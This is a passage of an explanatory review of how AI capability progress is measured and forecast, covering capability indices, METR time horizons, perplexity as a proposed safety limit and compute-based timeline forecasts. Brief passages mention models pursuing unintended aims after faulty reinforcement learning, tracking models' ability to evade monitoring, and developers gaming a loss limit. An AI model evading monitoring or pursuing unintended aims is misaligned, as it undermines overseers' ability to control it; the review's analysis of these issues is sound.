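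A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its ability predicted. On GeoBench, which includes images, Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho, Denain and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. They also think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because so few models have scored well on them.

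### The frontier in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 points. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Eight days after the release, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

A year earlier, the best model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 154 points in a list from Epoch AI. The top score rose 20 points in just under twelve months, equal to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Bogaart and colleagues note that the new record is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but call it just one data point.

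Small differences between the top models' scores mean little. Gemini 3 Pro's score had a range of about 152 to 158, and GPT-5.2, two points behind it, had a range of 149 to 157. In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced its single best estimates and margins of error with a Bayesian method, which gives a probability for each possible value of a model's ability and so makes it possible to calculate how likely one model is to be better than another. GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. For models stronger than GPT-4, the new method moved scores by only about one point on average.

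Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in 2024 and 2025 as in the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Its later study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (described below), and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best description was one straight line for non-reasoning models and, for reasoning models, a second line that starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

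Progress on the fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, had not sped up. Models get only five attempts at each task and are not allowed to use outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained them much for. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

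The three also support each other less than they seem to. If benchmark writers turned to mathematics and code at about the time developers began training reasoning models, the scale would have come to give more weight to what the new models do well. The acceleration is probably real for programming and mathematics, but there is much less reason to assume it for anything else.

### Difficulty in hours of human work

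METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, avoids abstract points by measuring the difficulty of a task in human working time. Its method, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), has four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise carry out a set of software and research tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
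3. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*. The curve has the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The value of *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which its chance of success is 50%.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, not how long they take the model. A model with a horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may need only a few minutes for each.

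A model also fails about half the time on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon. The horizon for 80% success is about a fifth as long, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. On a curve with that β, its 80% horizon would be about an hour and its 99% horizon about a minute and a half. METR does not report a 99% horizon. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

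The original study found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
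| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The agreement in the first row is only partly reassuring, because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and used their old estimates in both columns. In the second row, the doubling time fell by a fifth although the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The 95% intervals for the two estimates of the trend since 2023 overlap widely, but the choice of tasks clearly affects the trend as well as the individual scores.

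Later models have hardly changed the result. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which uses METR's data on 26 models up to April 2026, shows doubling times of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

### Running out of long tasks

The new set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon still runs from 170 to 729 minutes. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the position of its curve depends on a few failures, and two or three flawed tasks could move the estimate by hours. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that the set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure.

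Most of the long tasks also lack a measured human time. People had completed only 5 of the 31, and METR estimated how long the other 26 would take. If the estimates were too high by the same factor, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time would stay the same. If that factor grew with the length of the task, the doubling time would change as well. Checking the estimate for a week-long task reliably would require several skilled people to spend a week each on it.

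Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the broader criticism that the tasks are contrived and the human timings come from a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. METR acknowledges the first problem. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work and reports that agents do considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. A horizon of five hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an engineer for five hours. The trend may still be informative if the gap between performance on clean and messy tasks stays constant, but nobody has shown that it does over the full range.

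Even a perfectly measured horizon would be an odd measure of ability, and it is more natural to count doublings than minutes. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose by 106 minutes in under four months, a little over half a doubling. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, had a horizon of 101 minutes, so if minutes measured ability directly, that one step would have been larger than all the progress in AI up to Claude Opus 4.

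Counting doublings also reconciles the time horizon with the ECI, which looks like a much calmer trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared the two for the models that had both and found that

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

fits fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, which means that ability on their scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. On this formula, every 4.5 points or so on the ECI correspond to one doubling. A straight line on one chart and an exponential curve on the other can thus describe the same progress, and the steepness of either picture is no evidence about how fast abilities are really growing.

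### Paid work and an open problem

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that somebody had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent achieved this on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

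These figures need less interpretation than an ECI score, because a client would either accept the work or not. But they still have no natural unit of progress. The rise from 2.5% to 21% is 18.5 percentage points and the rise from 21% to 41.3% is 20.3, so the second step looks slightly larger. In terms of odds, however, the first step was a factor of about 10 and the second a factor of about 2.6. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are only five points apart on the ECI, yet one completes twice as many projects as the other, a difference that matters a great deal to freelancers and isn't apparent from the general index alone.

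Like other benchmarks, the index covers only part of what matters to an employer. It doesn't measure how a system fails on the other 59% of projects, or how long it takes someone to notice.

Open problems in mathematics avoid some of these limits because they have no known answers to leak. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Mathematicians had failed to settle the question for 80 years, so the result was plainly new, and we can recognise that without a scale or conversion.

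The proof shows that the model crossed a threshold, but not how far past it the model was or how far short its predecessor had fallen, so it does not provide a rate of progress. To calculate one, researchers would need a list of open problems drawn up in advance, with known difficulties, but nobody knows how difficult an unsolved problem is. Some stay open because they are very hard and others because few people have tried to solve them. The same problem also cannot be reused as a test, because later models can learn the published proof during training, and it would then be hard to measure how much less compute they need to find it independently.

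### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as a different measure of how advanced the best models are. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use it to compare their models and base shared safety standards on it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. The quantity to watch would then be how well a model predicts, which perplexity measures.

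Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and agree not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. As a first step, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed collection of its own code, measured before any reinforcement learning. According to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The drop in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 is a drop in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. These values are low partly because code is more predictable than ordinary text.

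Unlike the other capability measures, loss has a definite unit and no maximum score that models can reach, though it does have a floor. It also began falling faster in 2026, a change that METR staff found very striking. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

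Some of that change may come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and may not have corrected for this. A model that reads longer tokens has more to predict in each one, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the text equally well. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the collection of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the acceleration. The change in tokens, at least, happened two years too early to explain a break in 2026.

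A more basic difficulty is that loss does not track ability closely. Loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the best models' ECI scores rose from 126 to about 154. Loss also does not show in advance what a model will be able to do. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

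Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the loss curve of its own models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, the most important being that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

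| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability, but a high loss does not rule out a much higher level.

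凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the other two drawbacks. A developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so evade the limit while giving up almost nothing. Developers under a limit might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that pursue unintended aims. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

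Kaplan's figures are convincing on the first point, since the losses are OpenAI's own and the differences in score are much too large to be noise. Loss is still a useful measure of progress, because it can separate better prediction from the improvement due to reinforcement learning. The ECI cannot, and it gives a lot of weight to the mathematics and coding that reinforcement learning improves most. The two measures are therefore more useful together than either is alone. Kaplan proposes tracking loss alongside the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

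The two companies' numbers cannot be compared directly because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A common limit would require a common test set, and a developer that knew the test set could train on it.

### The compute behind a score

A capability score does not separate better methods from more training compute or more computation per answer. After the release of a chart showing the losses of OpenAI's models by date, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without the compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its models improved so quickly in 2026 because the company trained them better or for longer.

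Outsiders have to guess how much compute was used to train a model, and their guess largely determines how much of the progress they credit to software. Suppose the best score rises by 15 points in a year, and every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points. If outsiders believe that compute grew tenfold, they will credit compute with 10 points and software with 5. If it really grew threefold, compute accounts for only 4.8 points and software for 10.2, about twice as much as they thought.

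Such errors do happen. Faisal reports that Sam McCandlish, another founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had been much higher, so a study that relied on them would have attributed gains from better methods to compute.

The computation a model uses to answer complicates the split further. Epoch AI's list gives many models' scores at particular settings, such as "high" for GPT-5 or 64,000 tokens of reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index at high effort. Ho, Denain and colleagues needed separate data on training compute to derive their sixfold yearly saving from capability scores, and their calculation leaves out the computation used for each answer.

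## Gains in ability at a fixed amount of training compute

The fixed-compute measure leaves out the gains from larger training runs. Calculating it requires both an ability score and a training compute figure for the same model, and few models have both.

### One set of data, two rates

Ho, Denain and colleagues matched models' scores on their common capability scale, which underlies the ECI, with estimates of training compute. Their equation, S = k ln F + b, requires a value for k, the rate at which ability rises with the logarithm of compute. They estimated k from families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. After they excluded distilled models, only three families had enough scores, all from Meta and with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of ability.

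They could then calculate b, the quality of the methods, for every other model. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.3 units per year, which is the gain in ability at fixed compute. Equivalently, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, per year.

A gain of 0.3 units is about 7 points on the ECI, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. It roughly triples a model's time horizon, according to the conversion that Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted. The best models improved by 0.55 units per year in total, so software contributed a little over half of the gain and larger training runs contributed the rest.

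The three families give rather different answers, shown here with 95% intervals.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Gain at fixed compute (units per year) | Yearly saving at fixed ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The gains in ability differ by a factor of about 1.5 and the savings in compute by a factor of 5, although both come from the same scores. With a lower k, compute explains less of the observed improvement and software explains more, and each unit of ability is equivalent to a larger increase in compute. Both effects raise the estimated saving. One unit of ability is equivalent to about 150 times as much compute with a k of 0.20, and about 4,200 times as much with a k of 0.12. The gain at fixed compute doesn't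 require converting ability into compute, so it varies less with k.

Other versions of the calculation show the same pattern. Estimating k from all models at once gives 0.22, which is probably too high, because newer models tend to be trained with both more compute and better methods. That value implies a gain of 0.21 units per year and a 2.7-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed for a fixed level of ability. A regression on compute and release date together gives a gain of 0.37 units per year and a 20-fold yearly reduction. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 estimate but found no good reason to drop it.

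### Comparing models that used the same compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues used a more direct method that does not require k. They took a frontier model, collected later models with about the same training compute, and fitted a line through those that set a new best score. They repeated this at 19 levels of compute. The median gain was 0.4 units per year, with results ranging from 0.1 to 1.6. They also searched in a similar way for models with the same ability and less training compute. The median reduction in compute was 10-fold per year, with results ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold.

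The two medians agree well, since a gain of 0.4 units with a k of 0.168 corresponds to an 11-fold saving. But each line is based on only three to ten models, and the researchers trust this method less than their main one. They also counted models as having the same compute if their compute was within a factor of √2 of the chosen level, so two models in a group could differ by a factor of two. That difference corresponds to 0.12 units, or nearly five months of software progress at the main estimate. The gain shows no clear trend with scale. It is 1.6 units per year near 10²³ FLOP, 0.3 near 10²⁴ and 1.2 above 10²⁶, where the estimate depends on three models.

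A much larger collection of models shows less uniform gains. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers can expect at each pre-training budget. They fitted these limits to earlier generations and checked them against later ones. The old limits held on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%, but the attainable score in mathematical reasoning kept rising. This is compatible with a general gain of 0.3 units per year if much of that gain comes from mathematics and similar subjects. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean toward those subjects.

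Comparisons between two individual models are easier to understand but provide weaker evidence. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took the same amount of training compute, but the newer one scores far higher on MMLU. Ho uses the scores of OpenAI's other non-reasoning models to convert this difference into compute, and gets an improvement of 2- to 5-fold per year, or between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold over five years. However, gpt-oss-20b also reasons before it answers, which GPT-3 did not, and OpenAI may have trained it partly on the outputs of larger models.

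Alibaba's Qwen models come closer to a fair test, because one company trained several generations at similar sizes. In one case, seven months of progress improved performance almost as much as quadrupling training compute, a rate of about tenfold per year. Two related comparisons over three months showed little improvement. Alibaba's reports on the generations before Qwen3 do not mention distillation, though that does not rule it out.

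### Post-training and reasoning

Developers can also improve a model after most of its training is over, with little additional training compute. Davidson and colleagues (2023) found compute-equivalent gains of 5- to 30-fold for most of the individual techniques they reviewed. When a smaller model with a technique did at least as well as a larger one without it, they took the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's as a lower limit for the gain. When a paper had tested a technique with several amounts of extra training data, they used the result for the largest amount because they were most interested in capable models. This choice suits a study of what is possible, but it raises the estimates.

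Reasoning models later brought a gain of similar size across many more tasks. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH. Spending the same extra compute on ordinary pre-training would hardly have changed the scores.

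In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg calculate the compute-equivalent gain by fitting an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's non-reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o is about 9-fold. Similar calculations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet give a gain of 1- to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold.

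The capability scale gives a larger figure for the same pair of OpenAI models. On that scale, o1 scores 0.51 units above GPT-4o, which is equivalent to 21 times as much compute with the average k, 13 times with LLaMA 2's and 70 times with LLaMA 3.1's. GPT-4.5, an ordinary model trained with more compute than GPT-4o, scores 0.19 units below o1, so the conversion extends the old curve beyond any ordinary model OpenAI had released. For the largest gains, Ho and Berg call the equivalent training run a "purely fictional hypothetical", because there is not enough text to train an ordinary model on that scale. A developer could generate more text with other models, but that would probably change the curve.

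Another flaw in the fit has the opposite effect, making the estimated gain from reasoning too small. OpenAI's newer ordinary models used better methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve attributes some gains from software to compute. This makes the curve too steep, so it underestimates how much extra compute an ordinary model would need to reach o1's score.

About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Models gained little on GeoBench, where they guess the location of a photograph, or on a test of creative writing. Scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points, but benchmarks suit reasoning training because their answers are usually easy to check.

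### What equal training compute leaves out

About half of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a logarithmic scale, came from longer reasoning when answering. The two models used similar training compute, but the newer one wrote two to three times as many tokens even without extended reasoning, and extended reasoning multiplied that by a further 10 to 20. The newer model could therefore use 20 to 60 times as many tokens to reach its best scores. If a developer's training compute is fixed because chips are scarce, it may also lack the inference compute to run such a model widely.

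The figure for training compute is also incomplete. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text that GPT-4o had produced, and generating text for it took about a quarter of its pre-training compute budget. Developers also train reward models, which judge another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the usual figures omit that compute. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the score on the 2024 AIME contest from 10% to 71%. According to Epoch AI, the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025. At that rate, a reasoning model and the model it was built from soon no longer have similar amounts of training compute.

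Training compute also excludes the compute used for experiments. GPT-5 scores 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, equal to a full year's progress at the frontier, although its final training run used less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The better methods behind GPT-5 may have depended on that growth.

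### Time horizons when compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this dependence into a model of METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. The derivation has four steps:

1. The horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *A* is software efficiency and *C* is training compute.
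2. Software improves through experiments, at a rate dA/dt proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. Here *E* is the compute spent on experiments, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find.
3. If *E* grows steadily, *A* settles into growth at λ/β times the rate of *E*.
4. If *Y* is proportional to (A × C)^γ, and experiments and training take constant shares of all research compute, the horizon grows at γ(1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of that compute.

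Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at 0.454 from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in compute. At that value, doubling effective compute makes the horizon about 1.37 times as long. A single slope fits both families well, with an R² of 0.949 after a correction for how efficient each model's balance of size and data was. But they inferred some of these horizons from ordinary benchmarks, and measured others less carefully than METR usually does.

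With this γ, the growth in METR's horizons implies that software efficiency rose about 3.5-fold per year (95% interval: 1.9 to 37). If the horizon doubled every seven months, effective compute must have grown about 13.7-fold per year, with training compute contributing a factor of 3.9. Software therefore accounts for about 48% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. With training compute growth held at 3.9-fold, the 95% interval for software efficiency puts this share between a third and nearly three-quarters.

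This share is close to the one implied by the capability scale, but the estimated gain is smaller. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a year of software progress makes the horizon 1.8 times as long at fixed training compute, compared with about three times in the study by Ho, Denain and colleagues. The estimates differ mostly because Whitfill and colleagues assume that horizons grow about 3.3-fold per year overall, while the other study implies 7.6-fold growth.

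In the model, software improves because companies run more experiments, so halving the growth of all research compute also halves the growth of the horizon. The model therefore does not imply that half of the progress would continue if compute stopped growing. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers and let their number keep growing, the horizon's growth still falls by about 45%. The model assumes there is no software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research and a lack of compute does not hold them back.

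In OpenAI's projections of its own spending, compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Under those projections, the model puts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. Higher milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The horizons in the two families also level off slightly at the top, and allowing for this in the model delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts a milder effect, because more investment in algorithms would make up for part of the lost compute.

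Recent data fit the model poorly. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an essay from early 2026, reports that horizons had begun to grow about tenfold per year although compute spending was not growing any faster. With γ at 0.454 and compute still growing 3.9-fold per year, software efficiency would have to rise about 41-fold per year to explain this. It seems more likely that reasoning training changed the relation between compute and the horizon, in which case a γ from two older model families is a poor guide to newer models. The essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget. Growth in the best ECI score had not slowed by November 2026.

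The model also assumes that better software multiplies the value of compute equally at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms increase ability only when there is enough training compute to use them. A developer with fixed compute would then soon stop improving, even if software had seemed to progress quickly while compute was growing. But researchers have aimed much of their work at large training runs because they expected to have the compute. If they expected it to stay fixed, they might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

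## Forecasts of when abilities arrive and spread

One way to forecast when a new ability will arrive is to assume it requires a fixed amount of computation and estimate when someone will be able to afford that amount. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and predicted human-level machines by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. His method needed little more than a trend in hardware. Later forecasters also allowed for better algorithms, so they had to choose a rate of software progress. The measured rates came from studies of how the compute needed for a fixed performance level changes over time.

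### A fixed requirement and two rates

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a system with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. A low estimate comes from the number of operations a brain performs in its first 30 years, which is about 10²⁴ if it performs 10¹⁵ per second. A very high estimate comes from the number performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors over the course of evolution, perhaps 10⁴¹. Cotra weighted several such estimates and arrived at a median arrival date of 2050.

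Cotra assumed that better software would halve the compute requirement only every two to three years, although Hernandez and Brown had just measured a halving time of 16 months for image classifiers. The assumed rate was slower because researchers can test ideas repeatedly on an existing benchmark, but not on a system nobody can yet afford to train.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the rate matters. Suppose the ability requires 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods, and the largest training run in 2020 used 10²⁴. Compute and software together have to make up eight factors of ten. If training compute grows by a factor *g* each year and software efficiency by a factor *s*, this takes

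years = 8 / (log₁₀ g + log₁₀ s)

| Growth in training compute | Software progress | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold per year | 1.32-fold (halving every 30 months) | 11.1 | 2031 |
| 4-fold per year | 3-fold | 7.4 | 2027 |
| 2-fold per year | 1.32-fold | 19.0 | 2039 |
| 2-fold per year | 3-fold | 10.3 | 2030 |

The slower software rate delays the date by less than four years if compute grows fourfold, and by almost nine years if it doubles. Cotra expected spending growth to slow eventually, so the forecast was sensitive to the software rate. Language models later improved at closer to the 3-fold rate.

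The requirement is far more uncertain than the rate of progress, as the range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ shows. But this uncertainty matters less when progress is faster. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 2.4 years in the third row of the table and by only 0.9 years in the second.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) kept the idea of a compute requirement but added a second one, estimating the gap in effective compute between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them. In the model, software progress depends on research effort and on compute for experiments, so its rate can change over time. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI for 2040. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than those settings allowed, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.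 Because the update corrects for both compute and algorithms, it doesn't show how much of the shift came from the rate of software progress alone.

Slower software improvement also lengthens the transition. Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of about 10,000. If compute grows fourfold per year and both rates stay constant, closing the gap takes 5.5 years when software improves 1.32-fold per year and 3.7 years when it improves 3-fold.

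Both forecasts take a rate measured on abilities that models already have and apply it to an ability that no model has yet. This extrapolation is reliable only if the old and new scaling curves stay parallel as scale increases. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest compute savings grow with scale, a rate measured on small image classifiers was likely too low for the largest training runs.

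### Time horizons as the target

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaces the brain with a benchmark. It comes from the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland and which had published the scenario *AI 2027* that April. The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Leaving out the effect of AI on research itself, the forecast works like this:

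1. Project the leading developer's training compute and software efficiency, and multiply them to get effective compute.
2. Fit the relation between effective compute and METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete.
3. Guess the time horizon that an automated coder would need.
4. Find the effective compute that corresponds to this horizon, and the date when the developer will have it.

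The currency is still compute, as in Cotra's forecast, but a capability measure now sets the requirement.

The third step is very imprecise. Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would have to reach 100 years. The two horizons are about ten doublings apart, or nearly three and a half years at four months per doubling.

The shape of the trend affects the forecast even more. Kokotajlo's preferred settings make each doubling of the horizon easier than the last. He reasons that a system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a plain exponential never reaches. With a plain exponential and his other settings unchanged, the automated coder is forecast to arrive in 2034, five years later than under his preferred settings.

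In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates about a year and a half earlier. METR's new set of tasks gave a faster trend, and newly tested models stayed on it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

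An 80% horizon of one hour must double about 11 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, and about 12.5 times to reach three working years. If the doubling time is constant within each forecast, the old settings give roughly 69 months and the new ones 44, so the two changes together shorten the forecast by about two years. Kokotajlo's median moved a little less than that, probably because his model already had later doublings taking less time.

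| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The medians hide a wide spread. In August, Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### Coding speed and revenue

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted a better measure than time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they write that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about how the trend bends, which leads to vastly different dates. The forecasters therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement for an automated coder, and gave most weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

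Unlike a benchmark score, a speed-up has a natural unit and a meaningful zero. The speed-up factor is 1 if AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the factor minus 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The factor minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026 to May 2028.

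The starting value is the weakest of Kokotajlo's three estimates. A METR study found a speed-up factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff reported a factor of 4. The table changes the starting value and keeps the other two estimates.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
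|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The doubling time is also based largely on surveys. Anthropic employees' answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above the company's usual trend. They suspect that employees overestimate the benefit, but this bias would affect the doubling time only if it were growing.

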